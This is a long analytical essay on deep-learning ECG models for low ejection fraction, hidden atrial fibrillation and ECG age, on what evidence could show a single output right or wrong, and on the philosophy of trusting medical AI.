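Results from a study that defines low ejection fraction as below 35% and one that uses 50% may differ because of the definitions. The networks are also worse at finding mild weakness. In Leipzig, the AUC fell from 0.89 for an ejection fraction below 35% to 0.84 for one below 50%. According to HealthDay's *AI Can Accurately Detect Left Ventricular Dysfunction From Electrocardiograms* (2026), a model from Wake Forest University reached an AUC of 0.90 for values below 40% but 0.81 for the middle range.

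In the Russian study, researchers kept the same definition of a weak heart but lowered the cutoff on the network's score. At the original cutoff of 0.256, the network flagged 118 people and found 7 of the 26 weak hearts, so physicians would have needed about 17 echocardiograms to find each one. At a cutoff of 0.0163, it found 22 of the 26 but flagged 1,543 people, more than a third of the sample, so physicians would have needed about 70 echocardiograms for each one. The researchers chose the lower cutoff after seeing these results, so it would probably do a little worse on new people.

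### Does the echocardiogram verify the output?

The AI predicts that the ejection fraction is at or below a stated value. An echocardiogram measures the ejection fraction, so a physician can use it to check the prediction.

An echocardiogram can check the prediction if it is done promptly, if patients with negative outputs also get one, and if the reading is final. Research studies meet these conditions only in part, and ordinary practice often meets none of them.

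Ejection fraction changes over time. A heart attack can lower it in a day, and drug treatment can raise it over months. If a physician starts treatment after an alarm and an echocardiogram four months later shows 45%, nobody can tell whether the alarm was wrong or the treatment worked. Researchers therefore pair each ECG with an echocardiogram from about the same time. The Leipzig and Kenyan studies allowed a gap of up to seven days, and König and colleagues found that the length of the gap within that window made no relevant difference to the AUC. Other studies accept gaps of 30 to 60 days (Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, 2026).

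Outside research, patients may get an echocardiogram late or never. Pandey and colleagues did their study in Kenya because access to echocardiography is limited there, which is also why a screening ECG would be useful. Bollmann and colleagues note that in two randomized trials of alerts, one in primary care and one in hospital wards, about half of the flagged patients got no further examination. The predictions for those patients were never checked, though in principle they could have been.

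Physicians have little reason to order an echocardiogram after a negative output, and screening is partly meant to spare patients the test. But a patient with a low ejection fraction who gets a negative output then goes undiagnosed and isn't counted as a missed case. Statisticians call the resulting distortion partial verification bias.

Suppose 10,000 patients have an ECG, 800 of them have a low ejection fraction, and the network performs exactly as it did in 2019. Every flagged patient gets an echocardiogram, but only a randomly chosen tenth of the others do.

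| | Everyone tested | All flagged and one in ten unflagged tested |
|---|---|---|
| Low ejection fraction, flagged | 690 | 690 |
| Low ejection fraction, missed | 110 | 11 |
| Not low, flagged | 1,316 | 1,316 |
| Not low, unflagged | 7,884 | 788 |
| Sensitivity | 86% | 98% |
| Specificity | 86% | 37% |
| Positive predictive value | 34% | 34% |
| Negative predictive value | 98.6% | 98.6% |

The network appears to detect nearly every heart with a low ejection fraction and to recognise normal hearts very poorly, although it has not changed. The predictive values are still correct, because each is calculated only from flagged patients or only from unflagged patients.

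Researchers can correct the sensitivity and specificity by counting each tested unflagged patient ten times, but only if the tested patients resemble the untested ones. In a clinic they wouldn't, because physicians would send only the breathless patients for an echocardiogram. If the tested tenth included 44 of the 110 missed cases, the uncorrected sensitivity would be 94% and the corrected one 61%. Researchers could not tell from the data alone that the true sensitivity was 86%.

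The Kenyan study may contain a milder version of this. Nearly 6,000 people had an ECG, and fewer than a quarter also had an echocardiogram. The algorithm flagged nearly one in five participants overall (European Society of Cardiology, 2025), but 31% of those who had an echocardiogram. The researchers chose that group from set levels of cardiovascular risk, which may explain the difference. If the group's predictive values held for everyone who had an ECG, the sensitivity would be about 92% instead of 95.6%, and the specificity about 87% instead of 79.4%. These estimates are rough because predictive values may well differ between risk levels.

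Carter and colleagues partly avoided the problem because the device's output did not influence which patients physicians sent for an echocardiogram. But every patient in the study had an echocardiogram for some clinical reason, and almost a quarter had a history of heart failure. *Point-of-care screening for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction using artificial intelligence* describes a London study in which everyone also had the reference test, but all of them were already attending for an echocardiogram after a referral. In contrast, the participants studied by Attia, Tseng and colleagues had echocardiograms as part of a population survey, whether or not anyone suspected heart disease. The network found a smaller share of the weak hearts in that study than in the others.

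Positive outputs can go unchecked too. Gerlt, Chaudhary and Olafiranye (2026), in *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology*, give an example from the Apple Heart Study, in which a smartwatch notified 2,161 people of an irregular pulse but only 450 returned a usable heart-monitor patch. The study's positive predictive value of 0.84 is based on those 450 people, who may have differed from those who never returned a patch.

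The ejection fraction from an echocardiogram depends on how the images are measured. In the biplane method, the reader traces the inside of the ventricle in two views, and software calculates its volume as a stack of thin discs. The older Teichholz formula estimates the volume from a single diameter. The Russian survey used both methods on the same people, and the results agreed poorly, with one accounting for only 30% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.3). Attia, Tseng and colleagues kept the biplane values, which cardiologists generally consider more accurate.

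Readings by the same method also vary between manufacturers and between observers, as Bollmann and colleagues point out. Carter and colleagues used the values in the hospitals' own reports without a second reading, and acknowledge that a central laboratory would have been more reliable. These differences matter most near the cutoff. If a patient's true ejection fraction is 42%, one observer might read 39%, making the alarm correct, and another 44%, making it false. In the American study, 1,475 of the 13,960 patients had a measured value above 30% but below 50%, the range where an error of a few points can most easily change whether an alarm counts as correct.

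Networks also learn the errors in their labels. If readers at the training hospital regularly underestimated the ejection fraction in some group of patients, such as those with an irregular heartbeat, an echocardiogram read in the same way would confirm the network's mistake. A different reference test can reveal it. Bollmann and colleagues describe an independent comparison that used cardiac magnetic resonance imaging on 1,203 patients, where the AUCs of four models ranged from 0.83 to 0.93. The researchers had identified 51 published models, but only those four were available to test.

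The echocardiogram is still a good check. An ejection fraction of 25% or 60% is far enough from any cutoff that a few points of error don't matter, and a physician who receives an alarm and orders a prompt echocardiogram will usually get a clear answer. Negative results are the bigger problem because they are rarely checked with an echocardiogram. The FDA-cleared devices carry a warning that a negative result does not rule out a low ejection fraction.

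### A positive output and a normal echocardiogram

In a 2019 study, Attia, Kapa and colleagues followed patients whose echocardiogram had shown no ventricular dysfunction. Those whom the network had flagged later developed a low ejection fraction at about four times the rate of those it had not (hazard ratio 4.1, 95% confidence interval 3.3 to 5.0). Paul Friedman, the senior researcher, suggested in Medical Xpress' *Study uses AI to create inexpensive* (2019) that the network was presumably identifying subtle ECG changes that come before the muscle weakens. If so, some of the apparent false alarms were early warnings of a low ejection fraction.

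König and colleagues, who had no connection to the Mayo Clinic, found almost the same ratio with a different network at a different hospital, which makes a coincidence unlikely. Among patients with an ejection fraction of at least 50%, those with a high score had 4.04 times the risk of later falling below 40%. The score still predicted decline after the researchers accounted for age, sex and initial ejection fraction.

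Other explanations are possible. Some of the first echocardiograms may have overestimated the ejection fraction, in which case the alarm was right at the time. The score may also reflect something that raises the risk of later weakness without being an early stage of it, such as an old heart attack, which the Leipzig analysis did not adjust for. Only 14.6% of the Leipzig patients had a follow-up echocardiogram, and someone presumably had a reason to order it, so this is another form of partial verification.

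At the threshold that best predicted future cases, about 9% of the flagged Leipzig patients had developed a low ejection fraction by their follow-up scan, compared with about 2% of the others. The flagged patients' risk was therefore about four times as high, but still small. Half of the follow-up scans took place between 174 and 539 days after the first scan, with a median of 343 days. The AUC for predicting a later low ejection fraction was 0.68, well below the 0.88 for detecting an existing one.

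If every alarm followed by a normal echocardiogram counts as early, no echocardiogram can show that an alarm was wrong, because a normal result is always taken to mean that the disease has yet to appear. A physician who diagnosed a broken leg could not defend the diagnosis after a normal X-ray by saying that the bone would break later.

The device is meant to detect an ejection fraction that is at or below 40% now. A prompt and careful echocardiogram that shows 60% therefore refutes a positive result, whatever happens to the patient afterwards. A prediction that the patient has a raised risk of a low ejection fraction later is a different claim, and it needs its own threshold, accuracy figures and time limit. Without a time limit, five years of good health would not refute it, because the patient might still fall ill in the sixth.

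One year is a reasonable first period because the Leipzig rates cover about that long. Researchers could take 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged patients with normal echocardiograms and scan them again after twelve months, whether or not they have symptoms. At the Leipzig rates, researchers would expect about 90 new cases in the flagged group and 20 in the unflagged group. If the two groups had about the same number, the early-detection claim would have failed for that period. A supporter could reply that the changes take longer to develop, but would then have to say how long and what rate to expect.

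Longer follow-up is not always better, because over ten years many people develop a weak heart from causes that did not exist when the ECG was recorded, such as a new heart attack. A decline in the ninth year is therefore weak evidence that the original alarm detected anything. As follow-up lengthens, the comparison with unflagged patients becomes more important, and so does the problem of patients who drop out or die before the last scan.

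Even over a fixed period, a second echocardiogram can't show whether the risk estimate was right for an individual patient. If the risk is 9% in a year, a normal result is expected and doesn't show that the estimate was wrong. A low ejection fraction doesn't show that it was right either, since 2% of unflagged patients have one too. Physicians can check a prediction about a patient's current ejection fraction with an echocardiogram, but they can judge a prediction about the future only by the model's record in other patients. Bollmann and colleagues add that trials have yet to establish when such a patient needs another echocardiogram or a change of treatment.

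## Hidden atrial fibrillation and biological age: predictions with a one-sided test or none

Physicians can test a low-ejection-fraction alert within days by ordering an echocardiogram. They can test an alert for hidden atrial fibrillation only by recording the patient's heart rhythm and waiting for an episode, which may not occur while the monitor is on. There is no test for ECG age when researchers interpret it as the biological age of the heart.

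### Labels from another day's recording

Attia and colleagues trained their atrial fibrillation network only on ECGs showing normal rhythm and took the labels from the patients' other ECGs in the Mayo archive. They counted a patient as negative only if no ECG showed atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter and the medical record had no diagnosis code for atrial fibrillation. They excluded another 11,880 patients who had the code but no ECG to support it.

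For positive patients, the researchers used ECGs from as early as 31 days before the first recorded atrial fibrillation, because they assumed that the related changes in the atria would already be present by then. Of the 3,051 positive patients in the test set, 56% had their first eligible ECG within a week of that recording.

A positive output therefore means that a tracing resembles those of patients whose atrial fibrillation was recorded earlier or within the following month. But physicians want to know whether a patient with no known atrial fibrillation has had unrecorded episodes. The training data contained no positive examples of such patients, because anyone whose atrial fibrillation had gone unnoticed was labeled negative.

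This matters because atrial fibrillation that physicians have found can leave other marks on later ECGs. Physicians often treat it with drugs that act on the heart's electrical activity, and the Mayo group had already shown that a network can estimate the blood level of such drugs from an ECG. The study did not exclude patients for taking them. The episode itself may also have after-effects. Attia and colleagues cite a study of patients after cardioversion, a treatment that restores normal rhythm. In nearly a third of them, a pouch of the left atrium still contracted abnormally although the ECG looked normal.

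The accuracy figures fit either explanation. When Attia and colleagues tested only the first normal-rhythm ECG after the recorded episode, the AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.90. *Identifying patients with atrial fibrillation during sinus rhythm on ECG* (Suzuki, Motogi and colleagues, 2022) also reports higher performance when the algorithm included ECGs taken after the first recording of atrial fibrillation. A network that partly detects the effects of a recent, treated episode would be less accurate in people whose episodes nobody has noticed.

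The P wave may also carry a signal that does not depend on treatment. Scarring and enlargement of the atria slow the spread of the electrical signal, which can lengthen or notch the P wave. *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Electrocardiograms Recorded in Sinus Rhythm* (Mrak, Naji and Dinevski, 2026) describes an external test of the Mayo network in which saliency maps highlighted the last part of the P wave, when the left atrium depolarises. A physician can measure a P wave, but Attia and colleagues note that no single such feature predicts atrial fibrillation well enough to be useful. A long P wave makes an alert somewhat more believable, but a normal one does not refute it.

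### How many false alarms could be hidden cases

With a sensitivity of 79.0% and a specificity of 79.5%, the network correctly flagged about 2,410 of the 36,280 test patients and wrongly flagged about 6,810. Only 26% of its flags were correct according to the labels.

Attia and colleagues suggest that some of the apparent false alarms came from patients with undiagnosed atrial fibrillation. That is probably true, but such patients cannot account for most of the false alarms. Mrak and colleagues write that up to 15–30% of atrial fibrillation stays undiagnosed until complications appear, and *Deep learning analysis of sinus-rhythm echocardiography for the identification of patients* gives about 10–20%, depending on the population and on how closely physicians monitor rhythm.

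Suppose 30% of the atrial fibrillation cases in the test group were undiagnosed. The 3,051 known patients would then make up the other 70%, and about 1,310 people would have had undiagnosed atrial fibrillation. Even if the network had flagged all of them, they would account for only 19% of the false alarms, and the positive predictive value would rise from 26% to 40%. If 10% of cases were undiagnosed, they would account for at most 5% of the false alarms. The Mayo patients may have differed from the populations behind these estimates, but undiagnosed cases would have to be far more common than anyone has estimated to explain most of the false alarms.

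### A recorded episode and a clean monitor

A physician who receives an alert can order a heart monitor, such as a chest patch, a smartwatch or a small recorder under the skin. If the monitor captures atrial fibrillation, the physician can see it on the recording and confirm that the alert was right. Readers sometimes misread these recordings, as they do ordinary ECGs, and a second reader can correct them. In *Interrater agreement in atrial fibrillation diagnosis using one-week single-lead patch ECG monitoring*, experts reread recordings from a screening trial. They reclassified one apparent case of atrial fibrillation as normal rhythm with frequent early beats, and one apparent case of early beats as atrial fibrillation.

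A recording without atrial fibrillation shows only that no episode occurred while the monitor was on. Attia and colleagues report that monitoring for up to 48 hours after a stroke or a brief stroke-like attack finds atrial fibrillation in 2.4% to 13.9% of patients, while implanted recorders find it in 30% within 36 months. Some of those patients probably developed the condition during those 36 months, but many would have had a normal result after two days.

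A simple model shows how much the length of monitoring matters. If a patient's episodes are short and start at random moments, at an average rate of *r* per year, and the monitor catches every one, the probability of recording at least one episode in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*rt*).

| Episodes per year | 2 days | 14 days | 30 days | 180 days | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 4% | 8% | 39% | 95% |
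| 4 | 2% | 14% | 28% | 86% | over 99% |
| 12 | 6% | 37% | 63% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 52 | 25% | 86% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

A two-week patch usually finds weekly episodes and usually misses those that come four times a year. Detection rates in practice are lower than those in the table, because patients take monitors off and episodes tend to cluster. A patient whose four episodes in a year all fall in one week has the same yearly rate as a patient who has one every three months, but a random two-week window is much less likely to catch an episode in the first patient.

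Suppose that a physician, after an alert, puts the chance of hidden atrial fibrillation at 20%, and a 30-day monitor finds nothing. The chance drops to 0.3% if the condition would cause weekly episodes, but only to 15% if it would cause four a year and to 19% if it would cause one a year. The physician does not know how often episodes would occur, because none has been observed, so the clean result could nearly rule out the condition, leave its probability almost unchanged, or fall anywhere in between.

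By contrast, one recorded episode proves a negative output wrong, but no amount of recording without an episode quite proves it right. Some patients with documented episodes do receive a low score, and *Clinical and Echocardiographic Factors Associated With AI‐Estimated Atrial Fibrillation Likelihood* examines why.

Attia and colleagues compare their output to glycated haemoglobin, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over several weeks. A diabetic patient can have a normal sugar reading one morning and still have high glycated haemoglobin, and the network might likewise detect a lasting condition of the atria behind a normal tracing. But glycated haemoglobin measures a known chemical product of blood sugar, and repeated sugar readings over a few weeks can contradict it. Repeated normal ECGs cannot contradict the network in this way, because it makes its prediction from normal ECGs.

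The claim is also harder to refute if it covers future atrial fibrillation. Attia and colleagues describe the network as identifying a history of "or impending" atrial fibrillation. If a monitor finds no episodes, a physician could then say that they have not started yet, much as a supporter of ejection-fraction alerts might after a normal echocardiogram. The literature uses the term "prediction" inconsistently. Mrak and colleagues count atrial fibrillation found within a year of the ECG as detection and anything later as prediction. *Artificial Intelligence for Prediction and Detection of Atrial Fibrillation from Sinus-Rhythm Electrocardiograms* distinguishes models that estimate a tendency over months or years from those that forecast an episode within minutes or hours. The short forecasts are easy to refute because the patient can wear a monitor for the whole period, but the ten-second,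 twelve-lead models make long-range predictions.

### Monitoring guided by the network

In *Artificial intelligence-guided screening for atrial fibrillation using electrocardiogram during sinus rhythm*, Noseworthy and colleagues (2022) tested whether the network helps to choose whom to monitor. They recruited patients across 40 American states who had risk factors for stroke, no known atrial fibrillation, and an ECG from routine care. The network sorted the patients into high and low risk, and both groups wore a continuous monitor for up to 30 days. The 1,003 patients who completed the study had an average age of 74 and wore the monitor for an average of 22.3 days.

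The trial was not randomized. For comparison with ordinary care, the researchers matched the participants with similar eligible patients who had not enrolled, and followed both groups for a median of 9.9 months.

| | High risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Patients monitored | 633 | 370 |
| Atrial fibrillation found by the monitor | 48 (7.6%) | 6 (1.6%) |
| Patients monitored for each case found | 13 | 62 |
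| Diagnosed during follow-up, monitored patients | 10.6% | 2.4% |
| Diagnosed during follow-up, usual care | 3.6% | 0.9% |

Mrak and colleagues say that in this trial the AI-guided approach tripled detection, from 3.6% to 10.6%. Most of that increase probably came from the monitors, which the trial did not give to patients in usual care. Diagnoses rose by a similar factor, from 0.9% to 2.4%, among the patients whom the network considered low risk, although chance could explain that smaller increase (p = 0.12). Comparing the two monitored groups shows the network's contribution. Monitoring only the high-risk patients would have used 37% fewer monitors and missed 6 of the 54 cases.

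That is useful, and it also fairly tests how well the network sorts patients. Both groups wore the same monitors, so the yields would have been about equal if the network had sorted patients at random. Monitoring a group of 1,003 people can show that the model is wrong, even though it can hardly show that an alert about any one of them is wrong.

The monitors found atrial fibrillation in 48 of the 633 high-risk patients and none in the other 585. The trial cannot show how many of those 585 alerts were wrong. The table below estimates how many of the 633 had hidden atrial fibrillation, using the 48 detected cases, the simple episode model and the average wearing time of 22.3 days.

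| If episodes come | Chance that the monitor catches one | High-risk patients with the condition | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 96% | 50 | 8% |
| Monthly | 52% | 92 | 15% |
| Four times a year | 22% | 221 | 35% |

The same monitoring results fit a network that is wrong for 92% of the patients it flags and one that is wrong for 65%. They rule out an average of one episode a year, which would imply about 810 cases among 633 patients. Only longer monitoring could narrow the remaining range. The monitors may have missed some cases, since 10.6% of patients were diagnosed over the months of follow-up and the monitors found 7.6%. The most likely reason for the gap is that some patients were diagnosed after their monitor came off, though nobody can say whether they were already having occasional episodes when the monitor recorded none.

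### Trials and validations from 2025 and 2026

Recent trials have mostly tested longer or easier monitoring without using a network to choose participants. The American College of Cardiology's *AMALFI* (2025) describes a trial that randomized 5,040 people, with an average age of 78, from 27 British primary care practices to usual care or a mailed 14-day patch. The patch modestly improved long-term diagnosis and treatment with drugs that prevent clots.

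*Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch (2026)* reports a larger effect from longer recording in a Dutch trial of patients aged 65 and over with a raised risk of stroke, half of whom wore a smartwatch for 180 days. According to HealthDay's *Smartwatch-Based Screening Improves Detection of New-Onset A-Fib* (2026), physicians found new atrial fibrillation in 9.6% of the 219 watch wearers and 2.3% of the 218 patients in standard care. They found episodes without symptoms only among the watch wearers. Apple lent the watches, and two of the researchers disclosed ties to the company. The two trials studied different patients, so the difference in their results can't be attributed to duration alone, but the results fit the expectation that a short recording without atrial fibrillation is weak evidence that a patient doesn't have it.

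Two newer studies compare a network's output with the results of monitoring. *AI‐ECG for early detection of atrial fibrillation* followed 362 people from health examinations in Shimizu, Japan, and monitored all of them for a week. Monitoring found 11 new cases of atrial fibrillation (3.0%). People outside the low-risk category had 9.36 times the odds of atrial fibrillation of those in it, but they included people whose ECG did not show normal rhythm, for whom the network gave no prediction. Without them, the odds ratio fell to 4.89, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.88 to 27.1. Eleven cases are too few to show how much the network itself contributed.

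*Deep learning prediction of left atrial structure and function from 12-lead electrocardiograms* tested a network that estimates the size and pumping of the left atrium. Its developers applied it to ECGs from MESA, an American population study in which more than 1,500 participants wore a 14-day monitor about six years later. Among the fifth of participants with the worst estimated pumping, the monitor found atrial fibrillation in 14%, and this fifth contained half of all the cases. The AUC was 0.66, compared with 0.58 for CHARGE-AF, a standard clinical risk score, and 0.62 for a blood test. Because the monitoring came about six years after the ECG, these results are better evidence about future risk than about episodes at the time of the ECG.

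Some researchers have used later diagnoses instead of a monitor. In *Artificial intelligence 12-lead electrocardiography to determine atrial fibrillation risk*, Zheng, Roten and colleagues (2026) applied an existing algorithm to 21,842 UK Biobank volunteers who had risk factors for atrial fibrillation but no diagnosis.

| Model | AUC at 1 year | AUC at 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| ECG network alone | 0.73 | 0.69 |
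| Clinical risk factors alone | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Both together | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The network did about as well as facts a physician can read in the patient's record, and combining the two improved the prediction a little. The alert therefore gives a physician who already knows those facts less new information than one would expect from the AUC of 0.87 in the Mayo archive.

Mrak and colleagues reviewed 19 studies and judged the risk of bias low in 4, high in 8 and unclear in 7. They found no trials showing that AI-guided screening reduces strokes or deaths. A trial listing on Syfrah's website describes a study that will compare people a network rates as high risk with people it rates as low risk. The study will use a single-lead ECG device sent by post, followed by one or two rounds of 14-day patch monitoring.

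One result in their review suggests that part of the signal may be the patient's age. A Swedish-trained network had an AUC of 0.80 for hidden atrial fibrillation in a group of mixed ages but only 0.62 in a group of people of about the same age. Atrial fibrillation becomes more common with age, and networks can estimate age from an ECG, so a network that partly estimates age would do worse when everyone is about equally old. Other differences between the groups may have contributed, but a physician should be wary of an alert that mainly reflects the patient's age.

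Anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots, reduce the risk of another stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation. Attia and colleagues note that giving them after every stroke of unknown cause has no proven benefit and causes more bleeding, so physicians want to document atrial fibrillation first. But monitoring that finds no atrial fibrillation does not rule it out, so when a patient has an AI alert and a clean monitor, physicians must choose between monitoring for longer and waiting. Sau and Ng suggest that atrial fibrillation may be an exception to the rule that a confirmatory test comes before any major change in treatment. Physicians could offer anticoagulants to people at very high predicted risk, they write, if trials first showed a benefit.

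### ECG age: an error read as a finding

Atrial fibrillation labels contain errors because nobody can record every heartbeat. The labels for ECG age are almost perfect because they come from birth dates. Physicians already know their patients' ages, though, so they are interested in the network's errors, the differences between predicted and actual age. *Artificial Intelligence in Electrocardiography* (Elantary and Othman, 2025) lists biological age among the emerging uses of ECG networks, along with electrolyte disturbances and cardiovascular risk.

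The network learns to predict calendar age, so an estimate of 64 for a 57-year-old patient is wrong by seven years, as anyone can check against the birth date. Researchers then reinterpret this seven-year difference as a property of the patient, whose heart is supposedly as old as that of a typical 64-year-old. The birth date cannot be used to disprove this claim.

A network that predicted calendar age perfectly would leave no gap between ECG age and calendar age to interpret. ECG age is therefore useful only if the network's errors are informative, and a smaller average error does not make it a better measure of biological age. Large gaps are also common. If the Mayo network's errors, whose average size is 6.9 years, follow a bell curve centred on zero, about a third of all patients have a gap of more than eight years in either direction.

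The gap between predicted and actual age supports a conclusion about a patient only if it is more than noise, reflects the ageing of the heart, and is informative about that individual.

For groups of patients, there is good evidence that the gap between ECG age and calendar age is more than noise. *Deep neural network-estimated electrocardiographic age as a mortality predictor* (Lima, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) used a Brazilian cohort of about 1.56 million patients and kept 15% of them for testing. Patients whose ECG age exceeded their calendar age by more than eight years had a higher death rate than those with a smaller gap (hazard ratio 1.79), and patients whose ECG age was more than eight years below their calendar age had a lower one (hazard ratio 0.78). Results were similar in two other Brazilian cohorts. Random errors would be unrelated to who dies, so at least part of the gap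 carries information.

The same figures suggest that a year of gap is associated with a smaller increase in the death rate than a year of age. The adult death rate roughly doubles with every eight years of age, so if the two were equivalent, people with gaps of more than eight years should have had more than twice the death rate of people with no gap. The hazard ratio was 1.79. The comparison is rough, since the reference group included gaps of up to eight years and the doubling time varies between populations. A mixture of real signal and noise would produce this pattern.

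Physicians can get some idea of the noise by repeating the ECG. If two recordings ten minutes apart give ages of 61 and 70, the difference comes from the recording or the network, not from aging. Two matching estimates are less informative, because body build and some faults, such as a chest electrode misplaced the same way both times, would affect both recordings alike.

**The gap reflects ageing of the heart.** Conditions such as a previous heart attack, long-standing high blood pressure and a weak ventricle change an ECG and shorten life without being ageing in any ordinary sense. Lima and colleagues found that the gap still predicted death among patients whose ECGs appeared normal, which is evidence that visible damage is not the whole explanation. But other networks detect disease in tracings on which cardiologists see no agreed sign of it, so hidden disease could still be the cause.

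A hypothetical 50-year-old woman has an undiagnosed weak ventricle and an ECG age of 66. An echocardiogram reveals the weak ventricle, drugs improve it, and a year later her ECG age is 54. A supporter could say that her heart became biologically younger, and a sceptic could say that the network had detected a disease that got better. Both accounts fit these results, and researchers have no agreed measure of cardiac ageing, independent of the ECG, with which to choose between them.

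The supporter can avoid the problem by defining ageing as the accumulation of all damage, including disease. That definition is defensible, but under it nothing that raises a person's ECG age could count as a mistake. It would also be less helpful to tell a patient "your heart is 66", which sounds inevitable, than "your ventricle may be weak", which is a reason to get an echocardiogram.

A hazard ratio compares groups. Suppose that 5% of patients of a certain age whose ECG age is close to their actual age die within some period. With a hazard ratio of 1.79, about 9% of those with an ECG age more than eight years too high would die in the same period, and 91% would live. As with the risk of a later low ejection fraction, neither outcome would show whether the estimate was right for a particular patient. The gap between ECG age and actual age is also given in years, and a 9% risk of death does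 not show how old a heart is.

Individual estimates also shift toward the average age in the training data. An ECG contains limited information about age, so the guess with the smallest expected squared error lies between the age the ECG suggests and that average. For an ideal estimate of this kind, the typical output equals the average age plus a fraction of the person's distance from it, where the fraction is the share of the variation in age that the network can explain. The table assumes an average age of 55 and a share of 70%.

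| Calendar age | Typical ECG age | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 34 | +9 |
| 40 | 44.5 | +4.5 |
| 55 | 55 | 0 |
| 70 | 65.5 | −4.5 |
| 85 | 76 | −9 |

An ordinary 25-year-old would be told that his heart is nine years too old, and an ordinary 85-year-old that hers is nine years too young. Researchers can correct for this drift by comparing each person with others of the same calendar age, but the correction can change the message. If a man of 80 has an ECG age of 76, his raw gap is −4 years. The typical estimate at 80 is 72.5, so his corrected gap is +3.5 years. His heart is younger than he is by the first method and older than average for his age by the second, and no examination could show which message to give him.

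Physicians agree on what an episode of atrial fibrillation looks like, but hidden episodes are hard to catch. There is no agreed standard for what a test of biological age would have to find. A second ECG-age network would not be an independent check, because it would have learned from the same kind of labels. Some estimates of biological age from chemical marks on DNA also come from models trained on calendar age, so if one disagreed with an ECG age, we could not tell which was wrong.

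Researchers could report the output as a risk of death within a stated period, as a mortality alert does, instead of as an age. That claim would be better defined, but physicians could still judge it only by the model's record in other patients.

### What could show a single output wrong

The three predictions differ in what a physician could find out about a single positive result or, for ECG age, a single surprising gap between predicted and actual age.

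| Prediction | What could show it right | What could show it wrong | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ejection fraction | An echocardiogram at or below the cutoff | An echocardiogram clearly above the cutoff | Days |
| Hidden atrial fibrillation | One recorded episode | No single result; long clean monitoring makes it less likely | Days to years |
| ECG age read as biological age | Nothing | Nothing | No test exists |

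Published accuracy does not reflect this order. The first atrial fibrillation network had an AUC of 0.87 and the first ejection-fraction network 0.93, so they look similar, and ECG age looks precise because it is given as an exact number of years. Where hidden atrial fibrillation ranks also depends on how much monitoring a physician is willing to order. If a two-week patch finds no atrial fibrillation, the alert is still almost as hard to reject as an ECG age. If an implanted recorder finds none in three years, a physician could reject the claim that the patient was having regular episodes when the ECG was taken, but few patients would accept an implant for an alert that is probably false.

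## Trust without checking: when it is justified

A physician who cannot check an output, or cannot check it in time, can judge it only by the software's track record. Whether that is enough depends on what the record measured and how the physician intends to use the output.

### Trust and reliance

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on how people work with autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines. They define trust as the attitude that a machine will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and a mistake would leave that person worse off. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on. People tend to rely on machines they trust, but time pressure, workload and confidence in their own skill also affect whether they do.

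Suppose a 58-year-old woman has an ECG before a knee operation, and a deep-learning model flags a low ejection fraction. If 2% of similar patients have one, the alert has about an 11% chance of being right, as calculated earlier from the Mayo network's accuracy. One physician trusts the alert but does not rely on it. The next free echocardiogram is four months away, so the operation goes ahead as planned. A colleague thinks the alert is probably false, as most such alerts are, but still relies on it by ordering an urgent echocardiogram, because a weak ventricle would change the anaesthetic.

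Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty overtrusted a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake by rejecting automated controllers that could have helped. In the knee patient's case, a physician who starts heart failure drugs on the alert alone trusts it too much, while deleting it because most alerts are false shows too little trust. Ordering the scan, as the colleague does, is roughly what an 11% chance warrants.

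Whether an alert justifies action depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is right, *B* the benefit of acting on a right alert and *H* the harm of acting on a wrong one. Acting does more good than harm on average if *p* × *B* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *H*, so *B*/*H* must exceed (1 − *p*)/*p*. If 11% of alerts are right, the benefit has to be at least about eight times the harm. A scan before an anaesthetic probably meets that condition, since a needless one takes an hour and some money. Years of drug treatment without a scan would be much harder to defend. At 43%, the positive predictive value in the Kenyan study, a benefit about 1.3 times the harm would be enough.

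Trust can also be too general. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for how much a person's trust distinguishes between the parts of a system. A physician who has seen a network identify the current rhythm correctly a hundred times has learned nothing about the accuracy of predictions of hidden atrial fibrillation, even if both outputs come from the same company and appear on the same printout.

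Lee and See list three kinds of information on which people base trust: how well the machine has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it for. Physicians have little information about how a deep-learning ECG model works. They can find out what it was built for, which rules out some uses. For example, a network whose developers left pacemaker rhythms out of its training has no performance record in patients with pacemakers. Beyond that, physicians' trust has to rest on how well the model has performed. Lee and See warn that trust with a single basis tends to be fragile, so a few bad experiences may destroy it.

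### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Many philosophers would say that neither physician in the example trusts the network, because trust involves more than expecting good performance. Hatherley's *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (2020) argues that people can rely on medical AI but cannot trust it. He describes a thief who plans a burglary around a homeowner's habit of leaving at nine every Monday. The thief relies on her, but he does not trust her the way a patient in pain trusts a doctor who has treated him for fifteen years.

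Hatherley draws on several accounts of what trust requires that the thief's attitude lacks. For Annette Baier, trusting people means relying on their good will. For Russell Hardin, it means believing that they take our interests into account because those interests are ours. Other philosophers say that we trust people when we think they *ought* to do something, and that a doctor who accepts a patient's trust takes on an obligation. A network has no good will, and it makes no sense to blame it for a missed diagnosis. Hatherley therefore compares trusting an AI system to trusting the sun to rise.

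In *Trust does not need to be human*, Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020) reply that this conclusion follows only if we assume that trust is a relation between humans. In *Medical AI*, Mainz (2023) objects that at least one philosophical account of trust between agents allows medical AI to be trustworthy.

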